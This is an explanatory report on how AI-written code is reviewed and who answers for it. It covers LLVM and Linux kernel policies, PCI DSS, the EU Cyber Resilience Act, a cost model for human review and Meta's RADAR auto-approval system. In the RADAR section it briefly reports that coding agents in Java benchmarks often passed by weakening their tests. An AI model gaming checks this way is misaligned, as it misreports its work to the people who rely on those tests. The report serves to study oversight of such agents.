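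The policy also treats the contributor as the author in every case. Under that rule, Sumner would have counted as the author of Bun's port, and he would have broken the policy by reading only some of the code.

Agents may not act in the project's online spaces without human approval. The ban covers the @claude agent on GitHub and any review tool that publishes comments before a person has checked them. A developer may still run an AI reviewer and pass on its correct findings. That developer then has to discard the false alarms, which seems fair given how many findings the best AI reviewers produce.

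LLVM's maintainers justify these rules mainly by the time they spend on review, and they don't claim that AI-written code is worse. Reviewers used to look at almost any change, because someone who had put in the work to write one might become a long-term contributor. An agent now does most of that work, so reviewers learn much less about a person from a submission. The maintainers call a change "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the change is worth to the project. They also forbid using AI on issues labelled as good first tasks for newcomers, because those issues are meant to teach people the code.

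Maintainers cannot see whether a contributor has really read a patch, so they judge by the result. They can send a standard reply asking for more justification, mark the change as extractive, and finally have moderators lock the discussion.

Automated evidence can help a change get reviewed. The examples in LLVM's policy include a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves a program's meaning. The contributor must still read the code, even with a proof. The one exception is a bot that uses language models and a dependency checker to maintain build files for Bazel, a build system. This exception is sensible because mistakes in build files often stop the build, as in Bloomberg's C++ migration. However, LLVM says it will judge future exceptions by whether a tool is useful or creates work for maintainers, not by how much harm it could do.

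### What a kernel sign-off certifies

A change to the Linux kernel carries a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. The documentation for Gerrit, a code review tool, borrows the kernel's explanation that the line is there to track who did what when a patch passes through several layers of maintainers.

The signer certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text. Android's copy begins by stating that the signer wrote at least part of the contribution and has the right to submit it under the project's licence. Other clauses, which OfflineIMAP's *Developer's Certificate of Origin* reproduces, cover passing on someone else's certified work and agreeing to a permanent public record. None of these clauses concerns whether the code works, so a person could truthfully sign off a patch full of bugs.

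The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the origin of code. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An assistant used to find bugs may demonstrate a bug, write a fix and test it, but a person must review and submit the result.

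In practice, taking "full responsibility" means that the submitter answers to the maintainers, who can demand explanations, refuse the patch and distrust the next one. The submitter does not promise to compensate users, and the kernel's licence, version 2 of the GPL, disclaims liability for damage as far as the law allows. The clearest legal risk is copyright. According to LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, many developers worry that AI-generated code could lead to a copyright claim and a lawsuit like the one the software company SCO brought over Linux.

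The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* sets a standard closer to LLVM's. Submitters must understand and be able to defend everything they send. If they can't, maintainers may reject the submission without reviewing it in detail.

The two projects differ more over AI reviewers. Kernel developers have introduced a review bot called Sashiko, and Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that they run several frontier models on each patch to filter out invented findings. The bot provides an additional review, and the submitter's duties stay the same.

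### Disclosure after the Assisted-by tag

The Linux kernel's developers tried for most of 2026 to make people label AI help, then gave up on the label. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) reports that maintainers agreed in late 2025 that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions weren't welcome, and that people should disclose their tools. Linux 7.0 shipped with a rule that patches written with AI help should carry an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model.

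In July, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Another developer, Jeff Layton, wanted to remove the requirement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in the mailing-list thread *Documentation* that he wanted to know which patches were LLM-assisted so that he could review them accordingly.

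He later changed his mind, as did most of his colleagues. Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) describes the meeting on 8 October at which maintainers agreed to drop the tag. Only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle carried it, about 10%, while one maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used AI. Reviewers could therefore learn almost nothing from a missing tag. Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, argued that people can still learn from a rule what is expected of them, even if some of them cheat. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that he expects people to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

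The tag is no longer in the instructions, but Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that the separate guidelines on generated content were to stay unchanged. Under those guidelines, submitters should describe in plain words which tools they used, which parts of the change the tools affected and how they tested it. They should also include the prompts if a few prompts produced most of the code. This description is more useful to a reviewer than a tag, though people who didn't add a one-line tag may well not write a longer description either.

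AI-written code can get less scrutiny when it isn't labelled. A Tom's Hardware report, reposted by SoylentNews, describes a patch in Linux 6.15 that was written entirely by AI. The kernel maintainer Sasha Levin submitted it without disclosing this. Other people reviewed and tested the patch, but it still slowed the kernel down. Linus Torvalds conceded that it hadn't been properly reviewed, partly because it wasn't labelled.

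### Can an automated reviewer satisfy PCI DSS?

PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard. According to slides from PCI SSC, the council that publishes it, the standard covers organisations that store, process or transmit card data or could affect the security of that data. Requirement 6.2.3 applies to software that a company writes for itself or has others write for it. The company must review that software for vulnerabilities before releasing it.

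An automated reviewer can satisfy this requirement. The notes to 6.2.3, which the website WithPCI reproduces, allow "either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both". The review must check the code against secure coding guidelines and look for existing and emerging vulnerabilities, and the company must make the necessary corrections before release. The notes don't mention AI or limit automated review to rule-based scanners, so an AI reviewer should qualify if the company's assessor accepts that it performs both checks.

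If a company uses manual review, the reviewer must know secure coding and review techniques and must not have written the code, and management must approve the change before release, according to WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1* adds that "management" can mean a person with formal accountability for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a manual review involves three people. The standard doesn't specify who the author is when a developer has prompted an agent, but the cautious reading is LLVM's, which would rule out the developer as the reviewer.

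A company can avoid the rules about independent reviewers by having no human reviewers. Requirement 6.5.1, on change control, still calls for documented approval by authorised parties before a change goes into production, but those people don't have to read the code.

Stanford University's *Custom Application Code Change Reviews policy*, written for its payment systems, requires a knowledgeable person other than the author to review code changes.

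### The manufacturer's duties under EU law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, covers most software and hardware sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network. Its duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, meaning the person or company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. An AI model can't be a manufacturer, and a company that sells agent-written code has the same duties as one whose employees wrote all the code themselves.

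The manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and design it accordingly, and must not put it on sale with known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must check the outside components it uses, including open-source ones. After the sale it must test the product's security regularly and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. It must also document all this and declare that the product conforms.

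Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. The duty to report began on 11 September 2026 and also covers products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A manufacturer that breaks the main obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

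These duties do not require a person to read the code. If a company sells a router that runs Linux, the company is accountable to the EU authorities for the kernel, not the volunteer who signed off a faulty patch.

### Which rule makes which demand

| Rule | Who must read the code | Who must approve it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | The contributor, before asking for review | Maintainers, through normal review | The contributor |
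| Linux kernel | The submitter | Maintainers who accept the patch | The submitter |
| PCI DSS, automated review | Nobody | Authorised parties, under change control | The company |
| PCI DSS, manual review | A knowledgeable person other than the author | Management | The company |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Nobody | Nobody for each change, though some products need an outside assessment | The manufacturer |

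None of these rules is stricter for changes that could do more harm. Under the kernel's guidelines, submitters should expect scrutiny in proportion to how much of the contribution a tool generated. By that measure, a large AI-written driver for an obsolete device deserves more scrutiny than two AI-written lines in a permission check. Individual maintainers may ask for extra testing where they see danger, but the guidelines don't require it. The guidelines also exempt purely mechanical edits, such as renaming a variable. The exemption is reasonable for renaming, but the Jenkins edit looked just as mechanical.

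PCI DSS requires the same review for internal and public-facing software. According to the text that TrustedSec quotes, companies must rank vulnerabilities by risk, but this applies only to flaws already identified. The Cyber Resilience Act distinguishes between products by risk, but not between changes to a product. The makers of most products may assess their own compliance, while a firewall generally needs an outside assessor. Amazon's reported rule of two reviews for 335 critical systems comes closer to matching review to the consequences of failure, because it selects systems by how their failure would affect shoppers.

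### When a signature becomes a formality

Signing takes a second, and a person who signs every day may stop thinking about it. The kernel project's experience supports this worry. Most people ignored the Assisted-by rule, and in the discussion of Brauner's patch, Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before applying them. Levin's patch had passed review and testing even though it contained a fault. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes that reviewers approved without comment doubled.

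People may well check code more carefully when they have to answer for the result, as defenders of sign-off argue, but the effect depends on what they have to answer for. Someone who certifies only the origin of code has a reason to check its licence but not to look for a missing login check. A manager who signs for PCI DSS has a reason to make sure that the review took place and was recorded for the assessor. A manufacturer that could face a large fine over an exploitable flaw has a reason to find the flaw first, by whatever method works best. If scanners and fuzzing work best, liability could lead the company to pay for less human review.

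None of these rules comes with data on how many faults it prevents, so the size of the effect is unknown. It probably depends on whether anyone checks that the signer understands the code. LLVM requires contributors to answer questions about their code, which is harder to do out of habit than signing, because a maintainer can ask why a worrying line is there. A contributor could still paste the question into a chatbot and send back the answer, which LLVM's maintainers discourage but can't always detect.

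AI can also help a signer gain the required understanding. In October, Torvalds received a bug report about kernel code he found too obscure to follow, and according to Linuxstans he used AI tools to understand it. A test program then confirmed the reported bug and exposed three more, all of them in the kernel since 2013.

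## When a person must review: the cases compared

The rules of LLVM, the Linux kernel and the payment card industry don't require more review for changes that could do more harm. A team that wanted to match review to potential harm could consider five properties: whether the new code can be checked against the old program's behaviour, how deep the feedback loop is, whether attackers will search for untested behaviour, whether a failure can be reversed, and how similar the changes are to each other.

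| Case | Old behaviour as oracle | Feedback loop | Attackers will search | Failure reversible | Changes alike | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Java upgrades | Yes | Shallow | In some programs | Mostly | Yes | 79% shipped unedited, later faults unpublished |
| Google's ID migration | Partly, since large IDs were new | Mostly shallow | Unlikely | Mostly | Yes | Developers altered about half of the model's changes |
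| Bloomberg's C++ builds | Yes | Shallow | Unlikely | Yes | Yes | Owners merged 81% of those they decided on |
| Bloomberg's Python packaging | Yes, but few checks used it | Deep | Unlikely | Yes | No | Owners merged 33% of those they decided on |
| Bun's port | Yes | Shallow, except for some memory errors | Yes | Crashes yes, stolen data no | Partly | 19 known regressions by July, all fixed |
| vinext | Partly, through borrowed tests | Deep for security flaws | Yes | Leaked data no | No | 24 findings confirmed by one outside firm |
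| Cloudflare's login library | No | Deep for missing checks | Yes | Stolen access no | No | Two published vulnerabilities |
| Moonwell's price feeds | Yes, but apparently unused | Deep | Yes | No | Mostly | More than $2 million lost |

Many entries in the table are judgements, and nobody can rank the outcomes, because a merge rate and a financial loss measure different things. The table omits Amazon's Cost Explorer interruption because the agent reportedly ran a command, so there was no code change to review.

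A program's old behaviour protects users only if a check uses it before the release, so the first two properties have to be considered together. In the C++ campaign and most of Bun's port, checks based on the old behaviour ran before the merge and exposed many mistakes. But apparently nobody compared Moonwell's old and new prices before the vote, and Bloomberg's pipeline didn't run the Python projects' own tests.

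Attackers and irreversible losses explain the worst outcomes better than the other properties. The flaws in vinext and the login library mostly involved requests an honest user would have no reason to send. Moonwell's fault was visible to everyone, but bots turned it into permanent losses before the team could correct it. The uniformity of a change seems to affect the amount of work more than the danger. Moonwell's change also repeated the same swap, but one feed of a different kind was enough to cause the loss.

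Bun fits the pattern worst. It reads untrusted input, and one engineer accepted a million lines after reading only some of them, so the other cases suggest it should have gone badly. Yet Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code in July and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. Bun had far more checking than vinext, including a stricter compiler and constant fuzzing, which may explain the difference. It may also be too early to judge the result. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that finding no harmful events doesn't prove a treatment safe, and that it matters how thorough the search was. Bun's developers have searched thoroughly for crashes, but that won't reveal a missing permission check, because it doesn't cause a crash.

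People chose to write about these eight cases, several of them because something went wrong, so the cases can suggest which properties matter but not how much.

### What one review is worth

A short calculation brings most of these properties together. Let p be the chance that a change contains a defect before any checks run. If the automatic checks catch a share a of defects, the chance that one remains is p × (1 − a). A person who then reads the change catches a share h of the remaining defects, and each one caught saves the failure cost L. So

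expected benefit of review = p × (1 − a) × h × L

and a review pays for itself when this is more than the review costs.

Here are two invented changes, each of which would take $100 of a reviewer's time. The inputs are illustrations, not measurements.

| | Routine migration | New login feature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a defect, p | 5% | 5% |
| Share caught automatically, a | 95% | 30% |
| Share of the rest that a person catches, h | 50% | 50% |
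| Failure cost, L | $2,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected benefit of review | $2.50 | $17,500 |

In a hypothetical comparison, a migration and a set of changes to login code each contain 10,000 changes and 500 defects. Reviewing either group costs $1 million. Automatic checks leave 25 defects in the migration, and reviewers catch about half of those, which saves $25,000. In the login code, the checks leave 350 defects, and reviewers catch 175, which saves $175 million.

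The benefit per change is 7,000 times larger for the login feature. Weaker automatic checks account for a factor of 14 and the higher failure cost for a factor of 500. In this example, the damage a failure can do matters much more than how well the team tests the code.

An old program to compare with and a shallow feedback loop both raise a, and rollback lowers L. Attackers lower a because they look for whatever the tests missed, and raise L because they can do more harm with it. Uniformity lets a team estimate from a sample how many defects remain, though it isn't in the formula.

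The formula counts only defects that the automatic checks missed. A reviewer who finds ten problems that the tests would also have found has an h of zero. The formula also leaves out the delay that review causes and what reviewers learn about the code.

### Automatic approval at Meta

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that decides which changes need a human reviewer. Each developer at Meta was producing 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, and people were reviewing a falling share of them within 24 hours. Some of the changes come from an AI agent that follows stored instructions for one kind of task, such as deleting dead code. RADAR handles those changes as follows:

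1. It checks the record of the instructions. Over the previous 60 days, changes made from them must have caused no production incidents and few reverts.
2. Fixed rules exclude some code altogether, including open-source code and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting.
3. A machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause an incident. Only the safest 20% of changes continue, or the safest 50% if the instructions have a strong record.
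4. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every edit is safe, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person.
5. The approved change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it, and then merges.

The record and the prediction roughly estimate the chance of a defect, while the exclusions keep out some code whose failure would do serious harm. RADAR also blocks instructions with "test" in their names, so that agents can't change test infrastructure without human oversight. This precaution is sensible because agents in the Java benchmarks often passed by weakening their tests.

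RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. These are Meta's own figures, and they mostly show that RADAR is good at picking safe changes. The rates would probably also have been low if people had reviewed the same changes. Meta could measure the effect of skipping human review by sending a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers.

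A risk score can't find every dangerous change. In one example from Adams and colleagues, the model flags the 10% of changes it scores as riskiest, and these include 60% of all the changes that cause incidents. The other 40% are among the changes it scores as safer.

According to a footnote in the paper, experts examined all the incidents and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This is ambiguous, but it probably means that human review wouldn't have caught any of them. If so, h was close to zero for the defects that RADAR let through, and reviewing those changes would have been a waste of time.

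### Sampling a uniform migration

When changes are alike, people can read a random sample and estimate how many of the others are faulty. Suppose that a team reads 300 randomly chosen changes and finds no defects. If 1% of all the changes were defective, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so the team can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of changes read gives nearly the same answer. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had.

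A 1% rate can still mean a lot of defects. Bloomberg had about 6,700 C++ projects to migrate, and 1% of those is 67.

Whether 67 bad changes are acceptable depends on how much each failure costs. At $2,000 each, they would cost $134,000. Reading the other 6,400 changes would cost $640,000 and, if reviewers catch half of the defects, would save at most about $67,000. The team should therefore accept the risk, as long as the faults will show up in use and a rollback will repair them. At $1 million each, the 67 changes would cost $67 million, and a clean sample would not justify stopping the review.

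A clean sample is also weaker evidence if reviewers often miss defects. If they notice only half, 300 clean reviews put the true rate below about 2%, or 134 changes. Because the whole estimate depends on the sampled changes, it's worth running extra tests on them or having a second specialist read them.

The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for patients of different ages. Bloomberg classed 1,355 of its C++ projects under code generation. A random sample of 300 from the whole migration would include about 60 of them. If all 60 were clean, the team could conclude only that the rate of faulty changes in that group is below about 5%. A team worried about one group should take a larger sample from it.

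The sample must be random. Corchero and colleagues acknowledge that their team may have attempted the easier projects first, and in a campaign run that way the first 300 changes would look better than the rest. If reviewers find a defect, the team should correct its cause, regenerate the affected changes and draw a new sample. It also needs a new sample after switching models or rewriting the prompt.

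### Routing the dangerous parts of a routine migration

Many migrations are mostly routine but touch a few places where a mistake would be dangerous. For example, an agent might replace 1,000 outdated calls, like the Java address call in Jenkins, with 960 in ordinary code and 40 in code that checks logins, encrypts data or manages memory by hand. Reviewing every change would waste time on the 960, and reviewing only a sample would probably miss a single bad change among the 40.

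Developers already sort changes informally. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 36% said they judge a change's risk or importance to decide how deeply to review it, and 40% use similar judgements to order their review queue. One developer looks at a colleague's pull requests because that colleague works on critical areas. This clue disappears when the same agent opens every pull request, so a team needs rules based on the code itself:

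1. Divide the migration into small changes and send each to the people who own that code, as Nikolov and colleagues describe at Google.
2. Mark changes in sensitive places, such as the login folder, and changes with sensitive contents, such as calls to a cryptography library, `unsafe` blocks in Rust or edits to existing tests.
3. Follow references from the changed code to find sensitive code that depends on it. A small function that tidies up web addresses may look harmless even though a login check relies on its result.
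4. Merge the unmarked changes once they pass the automatic checks.
5. Give each marked change to a specialist with a specific question, such as whether any address could pass the check but lead to a different host.

The reference search that Ziftci and colleagues used to find IDs would work for the third step. The specialist should also receive the test results and the name of whoever will maintain the change. Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* said that evidence and clear ownership affect their willingness to proceed, and that AI authorship alone doesn't decide it.

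With the figures from the two invented examples, skipping review of the 960 ordinary changes saves $96,000 of reviewers' time and gives up $2,400 of expected benefit. Reviewing the 40 dangerous ones costs $4,000 and has an expected benefit of $700,000. If the rules miss one dangerous change, the team loses $17,500 of expected benefit, enough to pay for 175 unnecessary reviews. The rules should therefore be broad, and a person should review any doubtful change.

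*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes similar fast and high-risk lanes, and warns that a system could mistake a high-risk change for a low-risk one. It recommends adding a stage to review the routing decisions. A person could do this by reading a random sample of the unmarked changes and checking only whether the rules should have marked them.

Broad rules can also flag too much code for review. Bun's Rust code has about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, so a $100 review of each would cost $1.3 million, nearly eight times what the model cost. The team could begin with the uses that handle untrusted input. But a search for `unsafe` would miss some memory errors. For example, the line that made Bun free a pipe's memory twice is not marked `unsafe` in the simplified code that Sumner published. In a port like this one, the rules should also flag any code that passes memory to a C library.

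### Objection: the failure cost is often unknown

Moonwell's change had a routine purpose, and someone asked beforehand what a mistake in it might cost could easily have given a small figure. A team that can't estimate L can turn the formula around and calculate how large L must be for a review to pay for itself:

break-even L = cost of review / (p × (1 − a) × h)

This is $80,000 for the invented migration and about $5,700 for the login feature. The cost of a flaw in a login system is hard to estimate, but it clearly could be more than $5,700.

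The usual cost of a failure can be a poor guide, because a few failures may cost far more than the rest. Suppose that 99% of the faults in the migration cost $2,000 and 1% cost $10 million. The average is then about $102,000, and a review is worth about $127 instead of $2.50. A team that estimated L from its last 20 incidents would probably not have seen any of the $10 million faults. It's safer to judge a change by the worst the code could do if it failed, such as move money or reveal private data, than by what the change is meant to do.

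In some cases, it is still unclear whether the loss would reach the break-even figure. The estimates of p, a and h are also uncertain, so a benefit of $120 against a cost of $100 is too close to give a clear answer. The formula is most useful when the benefit and cost differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Objection: reviewers may catch very little

In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, only 3% of reviewers without security instructions noticed the password in the log. With h at 3%, reviewing the invented login feature would still have an expected benefit of $1,050, more than its $100 cost. But the expected loss after the review would be nearly $34,000 per change, and even with h at 50% it would be $17,500. A review can therefore be well worth its cost and still leave code that is too dangerous to release. The team would also need tests for forbidden behaviour or a way to limit the damage,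 such as a cap on the money the code can move.

The benefit is proportional to h, so a team gains a lot by improving its reviews. It can start by telling reviewers to look for security problems, which helped so much in that experiment. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) cites a study of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, in which reviewers were better at identifying security defects when reviews were longer and worse when changes were spread over many directories. Dividing a migration into small changes and giving specialists time to read the dangerous ones should therefore help.

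Reviewers also catch some kinds of defects more often than others. Earlier research summarised in *SeRe* (2026) found that they often flag race conditions, faults that depend on timing, but often miss SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes a database command. A team can test for SQL injection automatically and have its reviewers focus on other problems. *SeRe* also cites a study of 3,126 open-source projects in which thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers made little difference.

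In some projects, h may be zero because nobody else reads the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that, among merged pull requests, the same account opened and merged 77.51% of those by agents, compared with 57.63% of those by people. Another person may have reviewed some of these before the merge, but a merge record is not evidence of an independent review.

### Objection: one mistake can be in every change

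The formula treats each change separately, but an automated migration can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. For its Python campaign, Bloomberg built a single list that maps the library names used in code to the names the installer needs. One wrong entry could install the wrong library in every project that uses that name. If 67 services failed on the same morning, they could do much more harm than 67 failures spread over a year, because the same few engineers would have to repair them all while other services stayed down.

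Sampling easily finds a mistake that affects many changes, but only if the reviewers recognise it. Someone who doesn't know that a library has two names could approve the wrong one in all 300 sampled changes. AI reviewers often miss the same flaws as one another, so adding more of them catches fewer extra flaws than their separate scores suggest.

People should therefore review whatever the changes have in common, even if they don't review each change. Suppose a template might contain a mistake that would break all 6,700 projects at $2,000 each. The failure cost is then $13.4 million. With the same p, a and h as in the invented migration, one review of the template is worth $16,750, so a team should be willing to spend several days on it, even though it shouldn't spend $100 on each change.

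This works best if the shared part is small enough to read. In Bloomberg's C++ campaign, the model only extracted facts from each old build file, and fixed templates generated the new one, so Corchero and colleagues could fix a template bug in every project with a single correction. Meta does something similar with edits made entirely by fixed rules. A person approves the rules, and RADAR then merges the resulting changes without an AI review of each one.

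A team can also limit how many changes merge before it learns whether the first ones worked. Meta sets a daily limit for each set of instructions and raises it to as many as 2,000 changes for those with a good record. The limit helps only if the team finds the first faults before most of the changes have merged. A wrong library name will probably show up as soon as the affected programs run, but a missing permission check might stay hidden until the migration is complete. A person therefore needs to look for missing permission checks before the first change merges.
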